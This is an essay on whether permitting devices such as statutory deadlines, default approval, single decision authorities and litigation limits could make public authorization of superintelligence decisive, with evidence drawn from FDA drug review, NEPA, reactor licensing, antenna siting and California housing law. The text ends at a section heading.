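# Deadlines, default approval, single deciders and limits on lawsuits: could they make public authorization of advanced AI decisive?

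## What problem are these devices meant to solve?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, by which they mean AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They say the prohibition should not be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and strong public "buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

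The signatories want a consent procedure, in which a public body or the public must say yes before something may go ahead. Building permits and medicine approvals are examples. But while a builder knows which office issues the permit, the Statement names no body to judge whether scientists agree. It also doesn't provide for a vote, set a threshold for "broad" or "strong", or set a date on which anyone must take up the question.

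The gap matters because people can count the same opinions in very different ways. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's own announcement, Hardin (2026) reports that 64% of Americans polled thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, speaks there of the "95% of Americans" who don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently counting everyone outside the 5%. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would accept it once someone has confirmed that it is safe. If that 30% never changed their minds, support could not rise above 70%,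 and a rule that defined "strong" support as three quarters would amount to a permanent ban.

The drafters left the details out on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who signed the statement, defends the omission in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, saying the aim was to make widespread opposition visible and that policy could come later. He relays Tegmark's comparison with child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Unlike a ban on child labour, though, a conditional prohibition needs a way to end, and the missing definitions make it hard to decide when it should.

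Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a related complaint. He wrote that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" part worried him because he could not see how research would proceed under it. He explained why in a debate with Tegmark on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?* He argued that someone has to build at least large parts of such a system to find out whether it is safe. Under a prohibition, only a specially licensed group could do so, and that group would then hold a monopoly on the technology. One might add that it would also hold a monopoly on the evidence for lifting the ban.

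### Two decisions that look like one

Tegmark replied to Ball that a law need not define superintelligence. He argued that it could instead require a company to show independent experts that its system meets safety standards, as a drug maker does for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with stricter standards for more dangerous classes of product. Ball remarked that this is a licensing regime for advanced AI systems, and Tegmark agreed, though neither man dwelt on how much this changed the subject.

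Lifting a prohibition is a one-time decision about whether anyone may build a whole class of system, while licensing is a repeated decision about individual systems, each with an applicant and test results to review. An agency's good record at licensing is therefore weak evidence of how well it would decide whether to lift a prohibition. The FDA, for example, has judged many individual medicines but has never had to decide whether medicines should be allowed at all.

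One detailed proposal separates the repeated decision from the one-time decision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues sort the training of AI models by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal, training between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 would require neither. This is the repeated decision, and the rules include a way to approve training. For the one-time decision, they offer only candidate conditions, including a years-long record of solved problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They leave the details open and expect that the halt could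 last decades. They suggest that a council make the decisions, starting with the United States and China and staying small so that the agreement is easy to modify.

### How consent turns into a veto

A veto point is any person or body whose refusal, delay or lawsuit can stop a decision. Ball expects a licensing law for AI to create many of them. The regulator might start with catastrophic risks, but democratic politics would add other requirements, such as a rule that a model must not cause job losses. Industries and professions that AI threatens would then use the law "as a cudgel to prevent technological change". Ball is predicting deliberate obstruction, but consent can also fail when nobody is hostile.

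The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal project in Oakland, California. The government was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company that leased the terminal would hire minority workers. According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the project had money and local support, and conflict seemed minimal, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed this to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", chiefly the number of approvals the project needed from different participants.

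If *n* bodies decide independently, and each approves a project with probability *p*, the chance that all of them approve is *p*^*n*. With 20 bodies that each approve 95% of the time, that chance is about 36%, so the project fails nearly two times in three even though each body is very likely to approve it. The chance of unanimous approval falls below 50% once there are 14 bodies. To raise it to 90% with 20 bodies, each would have to approve about 99.5% of the time.

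Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the result depends on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case. He is right. If the 20 bodies all rely on the same engineer's report, and so agree or refuse together, the chance of success rises to 95%. If they stay independent but the applicant may ask again after a refusal, at the same odds, each body agrees 99.75% of the time and the overall chance is again about 95%. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of how often real projects succeed. The calculation is still a useful guide to what to check: how many separate approvals a project needs, how independent they are, and whether a refusal is final.

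But asking twice takes time, and a long delay can make a project unprofitable even if nobody refuses it. Suppose a developer must spend $100 on land today for a building that will bring in $120 on completion, and could earn 8% a year elsewhere. The $120 is worth $111 today if it arrives after one year, $103 after two, and $95 after three. If the developer expects completion to take three years, buying the land is no longer worthwhile.

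*How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) estimates the cost of permitting in Los Angeles, where some landowners obtain every permit for a building and then sell the land and permits together. Soltas and Gruber tracked plots that came up for sale more than once and estimated that developers pay 50% more for vacant land that already has permits. Developers who bought preapproved land were also about 10 percentage points more likely to finish building within four years, compared with a rate of 35% without preapproval. At standard discount rates, much of the extra price is for avoiding the wait rather than the paperwork.

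This does not quite prove that delay stops projects from being built. Preapproval removes the risk of refusal as well as the wait, and the completion figures compare similar projects that may differ in ways the data do not show. The effect on finishing quickly is robust, but the effect on ever finishing changes with the statistical controls. Another study of Los Angeles, covering every apartment project that the city permitted between 2010 and 2022, also suggests that delay reduces building. Marginal Revolution's *Approval timelines really matter for housing* (2024) reproduces its abstract. Making approval times 25% shorter and more certain would raise the rate of housing production by 11.9% if it only sped up projects already under way, and by 33.0% if it also drew in new ones, so on these estimates most of the lost housing is in projects that developers never propose.

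Whether such a loss is bad depends on what goes unbuilt. Tegmark told Ball that he would be fine with a 20-year wait for superintelligence, but few people would accept waiting that long for flats.

### The critics of procedure and their critics

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the general condition "vetocracy". In *The Decay of American Political Institutions*, a 2013 essay for The American Interest, he argues that American checks and balances have made it extremely hard for electoral majorities to decide anything, because "too many actors can veto a decision to do something to solve a problem". He contrasts Washington, where the budget goes through months of committees and side deals, with Britain, where the House of Commons usually accepts or rejects the government's budget in a single vote within a week or two. One of his examples is again Oakland, where the port planned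 in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. The plan needed approval from many federal agencies and their state counterparts, and opponents sued over successive proposals for disposing of the toxic mud. A final plan emerged in 1994, at many times the original cost.

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the same complaint about his own side of politics. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) criticizes proceduralism, which he defines as "the full panoply of formal legal obstacles that an agency must negotiate" to get something done. He points out that Republicans who want less regulation propose subjecting regulators to more hearings, analysis and judicial review because these stop them from acting. He thinks liberals who want active government still defend existing procedures because they believe that procedure makes agencies legitimate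 and keeps special interests from capturing them, and he finds both claims exaggerated.

The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought this thinking to a much larger audience in their book *Abundance* (2025), which blames shortages of housing and clean energy on rules that liberals themselves wrote. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, counts Klein among the "abundance liberals" who have embraced Bagley's argument. The term "abundance agenda" now refers to a wider programme to make building easier.

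A serious objection to limiting lawsuits, part of which comes from Fukuyama himself, is that they gave power to people whom governments had shut out, beginning with African Americans. Segregationists controlled the Southern states in the 1950s, so a private association, the NAACP, had to bring the case that ended legal segregation in schools. A more efficient Southern executive, unchecked by courts, would have been no improvement. Similar concerns arise in current arguments over the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. McCarthy, in *The Fall of Permitting Reform*, reports that many Democrats fear that weaker judicial remedies would silence the public and harm the environment. McCarthy favours reform but shares some of this fear, because agencies may come to treat the law as optional if courts can never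 stop a project.

Fukuyama replies that the organised and the rich are best able to use all these openings, and that the poor are mostly not among them. That seems true of much lobbying, but the civil rights cases still count against it. A right to object serves anyone who uses it, whether a family in the path of a motorway or a homeowner who dislikes renters. McCarthy repeats the reformers' slogan that the public should have "a voice, not a veto", but officials can safely ignore objections that the public has no means of enforcing.

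### Four devices and a test

Permitting reformers have four main devices for keeping the voice and removing the veto. Each works on a different cause of paralysis.

A statutory deadline, which is a legal time limit for an authority's decision, is meant to address slowness. If the authority obeys it, the deadline limits how long an applicant's money sits idle.

Default approval prevents an authority from blocking an application by failing to decide. If the deadline passes without a decision, the law treats the application as approved. In the arithmetic above, suppose that four of every five failures to agree happen because the body never decides. Default approval would then raise each body's chance of agreeing from 95% to 99%, and the chance that all 20 agree from 36% to 82%.

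When there are too many deciders, reformers propose a single decision authority, one body whose decision replaces the separate permits of several others. This reduces *n*, the number of approvals needed. If 20 approvals are combined into four, each still with a 95% chance of being granted, the chance of success is 81%. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the judgment of fewer people.

Limits on litigation are meant to prevent endless legal challenges. Opponents get second attempts too, and an approval that has to survive 20 independent lawsuits, with a 95% chance in each, is back to a 36% chance of surviving them all. A legislature can shorten the time allowed for filing a lawsuit or restrict what a court may do when it finds a fault. The Fix Our Forests Act, a bill before Congress when McCarthy wrote, does both for forest projects. It cuts the filing period from six years to 150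 days and limits when a judge can halt the work.

An authorization procedure is worth little unless it produces a decision. It is decisive if the people who run it can say yes, can say no, must do one or the other by a known date, and can expect their answer to hold. Speed is a poor measure of this, because an office can approve applications quickly without judging them. Saying yes requires criteria that some real applicant could meet. Saying no must be a real option, which it is not for an office so short of staff that most applications are approved by default. An answer holds if the losing side cannot reopen it without new grounds, such as new evidence of danger, which can lead regulators to withdraw medicines.

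By this test, the Statement on Superintelligence does not describe a decisive procedure. It gives nobody the authority to lift the prohibition and sets no deadline for a decision. Nobody can properly refuse to lift it either, because a considered refusal would leave the prohibition in force just as inaction would. The devices fit the licensing of individual AI systems more easily, because an applicant files, a deadline can run from that filing, and a named authority must reply. Lifting a prohibition involves no applicant, so a legislature that wanted a deadline for that decision would first have to choose what event starts it.

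## Do statutory deadlines make regulators decide?

Whether a statutory deadline works depends more on what starts the clock, what can stop it and what happens if the authority is late than on the number of days allowed. If the clock starts when officials declare an application complete, they can delay it by asking for another document. But a company can submit an incomplete application and let the time run out if the clock starts on arrival.

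Legislatures use deadlines because they have little other control over what regulators decide. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell explain that the US Congress delegates decisions to agencies because they know more than it does, so it can rarely specify the right decision in advance, but it can set a date. Their data on federal agencies show that deadlines speed up decisions only modestly. They also describe two drawbacks. An agency with a fixed staff meets a deadline by taking people off work that has none. Agencies under a deadline are also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which take effect without the usual step of asking the public for comments first, and many courts excuse the omission. This second drawback is a problem for a consent procedure, because the deadline can prevent the consultation that the procedure was meant to provide.

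Agencies often miss statutory deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023) puts the number of missed federal deadlines at more than 1,400, but we can't calculate a failure rate from this without the number met. The R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* cites a 2012 count in which agencies had missed 47% of the deadlines in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Sometimes an agency never issues the required rule, as Bertelli and Doherty (2019) note in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*.

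An agency that misses a deadline usually faces few consequences. The main remedy is a lawsuit by someone the delay affects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), and members of Congress can also write letters, hold hearings or threaten the agency's budget. But a court can rarely tell an agency what to decide, and can only order it to decide by a certain date, which amounts to a second deadline. Courts disagree about when to do this. According to Sylvester (2024), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit holds that judges must order an agency to act once it has missed a date set in law, while other courts first ask whether the delay was reasonable. Sylvester prefers the Tenth Circuit's approach, both to that of the other courts and to "hammer provisions", under which a consequence written into the law takes effect automatically when the date passes.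 Approval on expiry works this way.

### Fees and review goals at the FDA

Drug review is the best-known case of a regulator speeding up under time limits. Before 1992 the median review at the FDA took 29 months because the agency had too few staff, according to *PDUFA at a Glance* (2026), a briefing from the biotechnology trade association BIO. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies for reviews and hire reviewers with the money. In return the FDA promised to complete 90% of reviews on time, which meant within six months for "priority" drugs, those that improve significantly on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative, and within 12 months for the rest. In 1997 the 12-month goal became 10 months.

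These goals are not strictly statutory deadlines, because no law requires the FDA to meet them, as KFF Health News points out in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency and the industry negotiate them before each five-year renewal of the fees, and Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The goals have force because the FDA would put most of its review budget at risk if it kept missing them. Fees covered 7% of the cost of the drug review programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, and the FDA's authority to collect them runs out on September 30, 2027 unless Congress renews it.

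Reviews did get faster, falling from an average of 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, by the figures that KFF Health News relays. The 2001 average was still almost twice the 10-month goal because the FDA can meet that goal by sending the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application. The company can then fix the problems and apply again, which starts another round. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives preliminary figures for applications filed the year before. The agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round, so the time limits have evidently not taken away its ability to refuse.

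The same report shows that the FDA reached the 90% mark in all ten review categories for applications received in fiscal year 2024. It met only 25 of 32 procedural goals, such as arranging meetings and replying to companies' questions. This is consistent with Gersen and O'Connell's theory, which suggests that agencies protect their most visible deadlines at the expense of other work. Results for 2025 are slightly worse. By the end of that September, the agency was on target in eight of the ten review categories and could no longer meet the goal in the other two, even if it finished every pending review on time.

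In June 2025 the FDA also announced a much faster track, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aims for a decision one to two months after a company completes its application. The FDA may extend the time if the data are insufficient or complicated, so it can take longer in the cases where haste would be most dangerous. The first approvals came in December 2025, so there is little evidence yet about safety, because serious side effects are often discovered only after years of use.

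### Approvals just before the deadline

A 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials replied that the data contained mistakes. According to the KFF Health News article *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter conceded some of them but said the agency's own records had errors too, and he stood by the conclusion. In the corrected data, the FDA approved 88 drugs near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 15% of them later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so correcting a few dates or warnings could change the result considerably.

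Carpenter returned to the question with different colleagues and a longer series, covering 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first examined whether the goals changed the timing of approvals. It estimated the hazard of approval for each month of review, meaning the chance that a drug still under review is approved that month. For priority drugs under the six-month goal, the hazard in month six was about eight times that in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the 1992 law. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the goal changed from 12 months to 10. It is hard to explain that shift by anything other than the goal.

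The safety analysis used 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the company's experience, the year and whether the drug had priority status. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice the other's.

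| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved near the deadline | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the FDA's strongest label warning | 3.27 | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | Yes |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 | No |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12% of drugs approved near the deadline were withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.5 to 32, so the data are compatible with anything from a small increase in risk to a very large one.

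Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for these steps. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them.

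*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009), an earlier paper, sets out why this might happen. It models a regulator who watches evidence accumulate and approves a product once waiting for more is no longer worthwhile. Let *s* be the variance that measures the regulator's initial uncertainty about quality, and σ² the noise in one month's evidence. After *t* months the remaining variance is 1/(1/*s* + *t*/σ²). If *s* = 1 and σ² = 4, for example, it falls from 1 to 0.67 after two months, 0.40 after six and 0.25 after twelve. The regulator learns less from each extra month than from the one before, so cutting a review from twelve months to ten reduces accuracy much less than cutting it from four to two.

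Carpenter and Grimmer then add a bonus for deciding on time. The bigger the bonus, the more often the regulator approves something it should have turned down, and the error rate can climb steeply. The bonus can also make decision times less predictable even as it shortens the average. One reason is that the regulator has nothing left to gain by hurrying once the date has passed, so a case that misses the deadline may wait a long time.

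In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the safety finding, arguing that the 2012 analysis omits obvious confounding factors and contains clear data errors. With cleaned data and additional controls, they find no robust or statistically significant link. The comparison group is also a problem, because it combines drugs so plainly good that the FDA approved them early with drugs that missed the deadline and were reviewed for longer. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline might do worse than both groups even if nobody rushed.

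Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) give Carpenter some support in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a study of dates that have no legal force. They found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, and more at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more reported adverse effects, including deaths, even after they accounted for the type of disease and other characteristics. They estimated that this leads to between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year, though they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner. If they are right, people rush before any prominent date, and abolishing formal deadlines would not stop this. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from the busiest periods a second review before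 final approval.

The evidence that time limits affect when regulators decide is much stronger than the evidence that they make drugs less safe. The safety question still matters when setting a deadline for a dangerous technology, because the FDA reviews products that companies have already tested on people and that it can later withdraw, and those safeguards may not exist for the technology in question.

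### Environmental reviews since 2023

The time limits that Congress added to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 have weaker consequences. An agency has one year for an environmental assessment, the middle level of review, and two years for an environmental impact statement, the fullest kind. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) lists a three-year limit for extraordinarily complex actions. The two years run from the earliest of several events, such as the agency's public notice that it intends to prepare a statement. The agency can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant, and a project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new schedule. The agency must also report each missed deadline to Congress and explain it, according to the *NEPA Deadlines and Timelines Reports* of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

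Environmental reviews have become shorter, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The Council on Environmental Quality (2018) studied 1,161 impact statements from 2010 to 2017 and found a median of 3.6 years and an average of 4.5. The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024. These medians are not directly comparable, because the earlier count ran until the agency's formal decision and the later one stops at the final statement. By the later measure, the median was about 3.1 years in 2020, so it has since fallen by about 11 months, less than the gap of almost a year and a half between the two reports' medians.

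Most of that gain cannot be due to the 2023 deadlines, because a typical statement finished in 2024 began in 2021 or 2022, before the limits existed. C3 News Magazine reports, from the council's data, that after the 2023 law agencies completed 39% of statements within two years, compared with 29% before it. In the council's press release, however, the 39% appears to cover all statements finished from 2021 to 2024, including those finished before the law, which would make the comparison less clear.

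The comparison would not test the deadline even if the figures were exact. Only 19 months passed between the law's enactment in June 2023 and the end of 2024, so any statement that an agency both began and finished in that time had to meet the two-year limit. Any statement finished by the end of 2024 that took more than two years had begun before the law. A fair test would follow every statement begun after June 2023, including unfinished ones, and none of these could be late before June 2025.

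An agency can also meet the limit by doing more of its studies before issuing the public notice, which reduces the official time but not the applicant's wait. Or it can write less. The law caps most impact statements at 150 pages, while *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (E&E News) gives a recent average of 661. Shorter documents may well be better, but page counts and official dates don't measure whether agencies still catch the problems that matter.

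### The 18-month limit for reactors

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors, to adopt binding time limits. The order calls for a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. The commission may pause the deadline only if the applicant is at fault. It bills applicants by the hour, and the order calls for caps on those fees to enforce the limits, so a slow review would cost the commission money.

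An early result looks encouraging. It shows that the commission's staff can work quickly on a favoured project, but very little about how they would handle a full queue or a design with a serious flaw. In December 2025 the staff finished their safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Kemmerer, Wyoming, about 18 months after they had formally accepted the application. The commissioners granted a construction permit in March 2026. But TerraPower had applied in March 2024, so the decision took almost two years, and the review was already a year old when Trump signed the order. The company also needs a separate licence to operate the plant.

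A cap on fees is an odd penalty for a regulator that is late because it has too few engineers, since the cap would leave it with less money to hire more. The drug law instead paid for the reviewers first.

### Staff or deadlines?

That difference suggests that money, rather than the goals, may explain the FDA's success. The 1992 law introduced the fees and the goals together. In its slides for a *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the FDA says that the first fees paid for more review staff to clear a backlog of overdue applications. The agency's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues. By fiscal year 2025, fees and public funds together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time posts in drug review, the FDA reports.

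Staffing matters elsewhere too. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that defends regulation, traces NEPA delays mainly to tight budgets, late communication and poor coordination between authorities. A deadline alone fixes none of these problems, and the many missed federal deadlines suggest that ordering an understaffed office to hurry often fails.

Extra staff cannot explain the timing of approvals, though. More reviewers should make decisions faster throughout the year, but they would not produce a spike of approvals in month 12 that moves to month 10 when the goal changes. Carpenter and colleagues found the spikes after allowing for staff numbers. Most likely, the fees account for much of the fall in average review times, and the goals account for when in the review the FDA decides. Nobody has tried the fees without the goals, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

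Fees and deadlines are hard to separate in practice, because companies pay the fees in return for a promise of timely answers. The law also lets the FDA use the fees only if Congress maintains its own funding, adjusted for inflation, so Congress can't use them to replace that funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics worry reliance on industry fees could affect the impartiality of the FDA's scientists. A regulator that must be free to refuse applications would be safer if companies owed a levy whatever it decided and did not help write its time limits.

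### What a faster answer is worth

The case for putting this much effort into speed depends on how much delay costs. The most detailed estimates come from the Los Angeles apartment study mentioned earlier. According to CoStar, projects there take nearly four years on average, including about 1.5 years for approval. Cutting approval time by a quarter would save about four and a half months.

Gabriel and Kung's estimate of the benefit has risen. A 2023 report put the extra housing at 18,049 units on a base of 71,532, or 25.2%, according to GlobeSt's *Los Angeles Must Speed Approvals to Meet Housing Goals* (2023). The 33.0% given earlier is from the June 2024 version, *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*. The estimated gain from finishing existing projects sooner has barely changed, from 11% in their December 2023 draft to 11.9%.

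The steadier estimate, of the gain from finishing projects sooner, matters less in the long run. If every project finishes a few months earlier, a city gets a burst of completions, but after that it completes only as many buildings a year as developers start. A lasting increase requires developers to start more projects, and the estimate of that effect depends on how they would respond to approval times they have never seen.

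A statutory deadline would make approvals both faster and more certain, as the estimates assume, only if the city kept to it. If officials met the deadline for easy projects but let hard ones run late, as can happen in Carpenter and Grimmer's model, the average wait would fall, but developers with difficult sites would be no more certain when to expect an answer.

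## What happens when silence counts as approval?

Under default approval, an applicant doesn't have to sue when the authority misses a deadline. But an unwritten approval leaves open questions that a signed permit would settle, such as when the approval took effect and whether the authority can still revoke it.

### From filing to an unsigned permit

The process starts when an application is filed, and people can dispute even that date. US rules give local authorities 60 days to answer certain requests to alter a mobile phone tower, counted from the date the applicant "submits a request". According to the Federal Register (2020), the order that introduced the rule did not define that date, so a city could argue that no request existed until the applicant had attended a preliminary meeting. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which wrote the rule, later clarified when the 60 days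 begin. The *Summary of FCC 6409(a) Rule Modifications* (2020) explains to local governments that they may not delay the start by declining to accept an application.

Officials then check whether the application is complete, and the time this takes may not count towards the deadline. In the Florida case *World Bank v. Lewis*, a state regulator had 180 days to rule on an application to open a bank. It received the application on March 11, 1980, but counted the 180 days from July 24, when the application became complete. That put the deadline at January 20, 1981, 315 days after filing, and the regulator missed that date too.

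Officials who find an application incomplete may be able to pause or restart the clock. If they ask for a missing document on day 55 of 60, a pause leaves them five days once the applicant replies, while a restart gives them all 60 again. The American Broadband Deployment Act, a bill now before Congress, would allow a restart for small antennas only if officials ask within the first 10 days.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the applicant has an approval but no document to show a lender or a building inspector. Under the bill described in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026), the approval would begin when the authority receives the applicant's written notice that the authority has missed the deadline. Applicants may also need to prove when they filed. Hillingdon Council's *Tacit consent*, a guide from a London borough, warns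 businesses that apply by post that they can rely on the council's silence only if they have proof of delivery.

Approval by silence can still cause legal problems later. In Spain it counts as a full administrative decision, and an authority that answers late can only confirm it, according to the European e-Justice Portal. This is a problem if the applicant never met the legal requirements. The Spanish article *Silencio positivo, revisión de actos y cosa juzgada* examines whether an authority can still annul such an approval after a court has recognised it. The Florida Attorney General concluded that a licence granted by default does not exempt its holder from the law that governs other licence holders.

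Two other arrangements let a project go ahead after official silence but don't treat the silence as approval. One is the waiting period in US merger review. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If the antitrust agencies do nothing, the companies may merge, but the agencies can still sue afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020, though it lost the case in 2025. The other is a waiver, in which an authority that stays silent loses its right to object but every other requirement still applies. If a state loses its right to block a dam this way, the owner still needs a federal licence.

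### Antennas: approval or a lawsuit

American rules for mobile phone antennas use default approval for some requests and leave other applicants to sue, so both remedies apply in the same cities.

| Request | Time limit | If the authority does not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change to an existing tower or base station | 60 days | The request counts as granted |
| Small antenna on an existing structure | 60 days | The applicant may sue |
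| Small antenna on a new structure | 90 days | The applicant may sue |
| Larger equipment on an existing structure | 90 days | The applicant may sue |
| Other larger installations | 150 days | The applicant may sue |

The first rule rests on a 2012 law under which local authorities "may not deny, and shall approve" a change that does not substantially alter a tower's dimensions. The FCC added default approval in 2014, and a federal appeals court upheld it the next year, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) reported. Local officials have little to decide except whether the change is small enough to qualify. When they miss the deadline, default approval usually gives the applicant something the officials had no right to refuse.

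Other requests leave the city more discretion. When the FCC set the 90-day and 150-day limits, it decided that a late city would face a lawsuit, not automatic approval of the request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Sets Timelines on Wireless Siting Applications* (2009). The FCC reconsidered default approval in 2018, when it added the limits for small antennas. According to its *Build America* (2025), it saw possible merit in the idea but expected the new limits to be enough, because courts would normally order a late city to issue the permits.

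A federal judge ordered the town of Colonie, New York, to approve AT&T's application immediately. Another judge agreed that Berkeley, California, had failed to act in time on a Verizon application but put off deciding on a remedy. An applicant whose only recourse is to sue therefore faces legal costs, a further wait and an uncertain remedy.

It is harder to say which rule gets more antennas built. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, credits the 2018 reforms with a 110% increase in small antennas. Even if that figure is right, the increase happened under a rule that only lets applicants sue, and while companies were building 5G networks, which need many small antennas. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, wants default approval for every type of request because it says delays persist. Local government groups reply that real obstruction is rare and the FCC can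 already step in, according to Wireless Estimator's *Mayors and local governments draw a line in the sand*. All of this evidence comes from advocates. In 2025, 16 years after setting its first limits, the FCC was still asking whether they prevented unreasonable delay.

The American Broadband Deployment Act would extend default approval to all the requests in the table. Democrats on the House committee objected that 60 days is too short for local boards that must give residents a chance to speak. In April 2026 the House Rules Committee dropped the bill from its agenda because it lacked the votes to pass, according to the *Federal Update* of the League of Minnesota Cities, which had lobbied against the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Local Orgs Happy to See Broadband Permitting Bill Stalled* (2026) gives no vote count but notes that a supporter still expected some version to advance.

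The FCC has been considering a compromise for cables. If a city took more than four months to decide on a permit, the commission would presume that the city had unlawfully prohibited the service (Law360, *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*). The presumption would make a lawsuit easier to win, but the company would still have to bring one. In November 2026, internet providers and cities remained far apart on permitting (Neenan 2026, *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting*).

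### California's neglected default

California has had default approval for building projects since the Permit Streamlining Act of 1977, but developers seldom used it. *Reducing Red Tape*, a guide to the state's 2025 reforms by the law firm Cox Castle, attributes this to a rule that silence counted as approval only if the public had received the legally required notice. If the city had not sent the notice, the developer could send it, but the procedure was "uncertain and cumbersome".

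The condition let a city benefit from its own neglect, because default approval did not take effect if the city neither decided nor sent out a notice. But the notice protected neighbours, who could otherwise lose their chance to object to a building before they had heard of it.

The old deadline was also weak because the period for a decision began only after the authority had made its determination under the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's counterpart to NEPA. A slow environmental review therefore delayed the deadline as well as the project.

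Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 130, the main reform, on June 30, 2025. It drops the requirement that the applicant give notice, so a missed deadline is now enough for approval. It also exempts much housing in built-up areas from environmental review, removing much of what had to happen before the clock could start. Local governments have 30 days to take final action on these exempt projects, though the legislature soon had to pass another bill, SB 158, to clarify that deadline (Holland & Knight, *California's 2026 Housing Laws*, 2025). AB 130 also sets a 60-day limit for "ministerial" permits, which officials must grant if a project meets fixed written standards, according to an earlier alert from the same firm (Holland & Knight, 2025).

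Another California law, AB 301, covers the permits a developer needs after the main approval. If a state department misses its deadline, the permit counts as approved, according to the California Assembly Housing and Community Development Committee. California is less strict with local agencies. When one is late, the developer has to go to court, according to the firsttuesday Journal.

It is too early to tell whether developers will use the new default. Lawyers who advise developers say the old one was rarely used and explain why, but they don't give a count. Even an unused default might have pushed some cities to decide on time, and a lack of default approvals doesn't show how often that happened.

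### A veto that expires after a year

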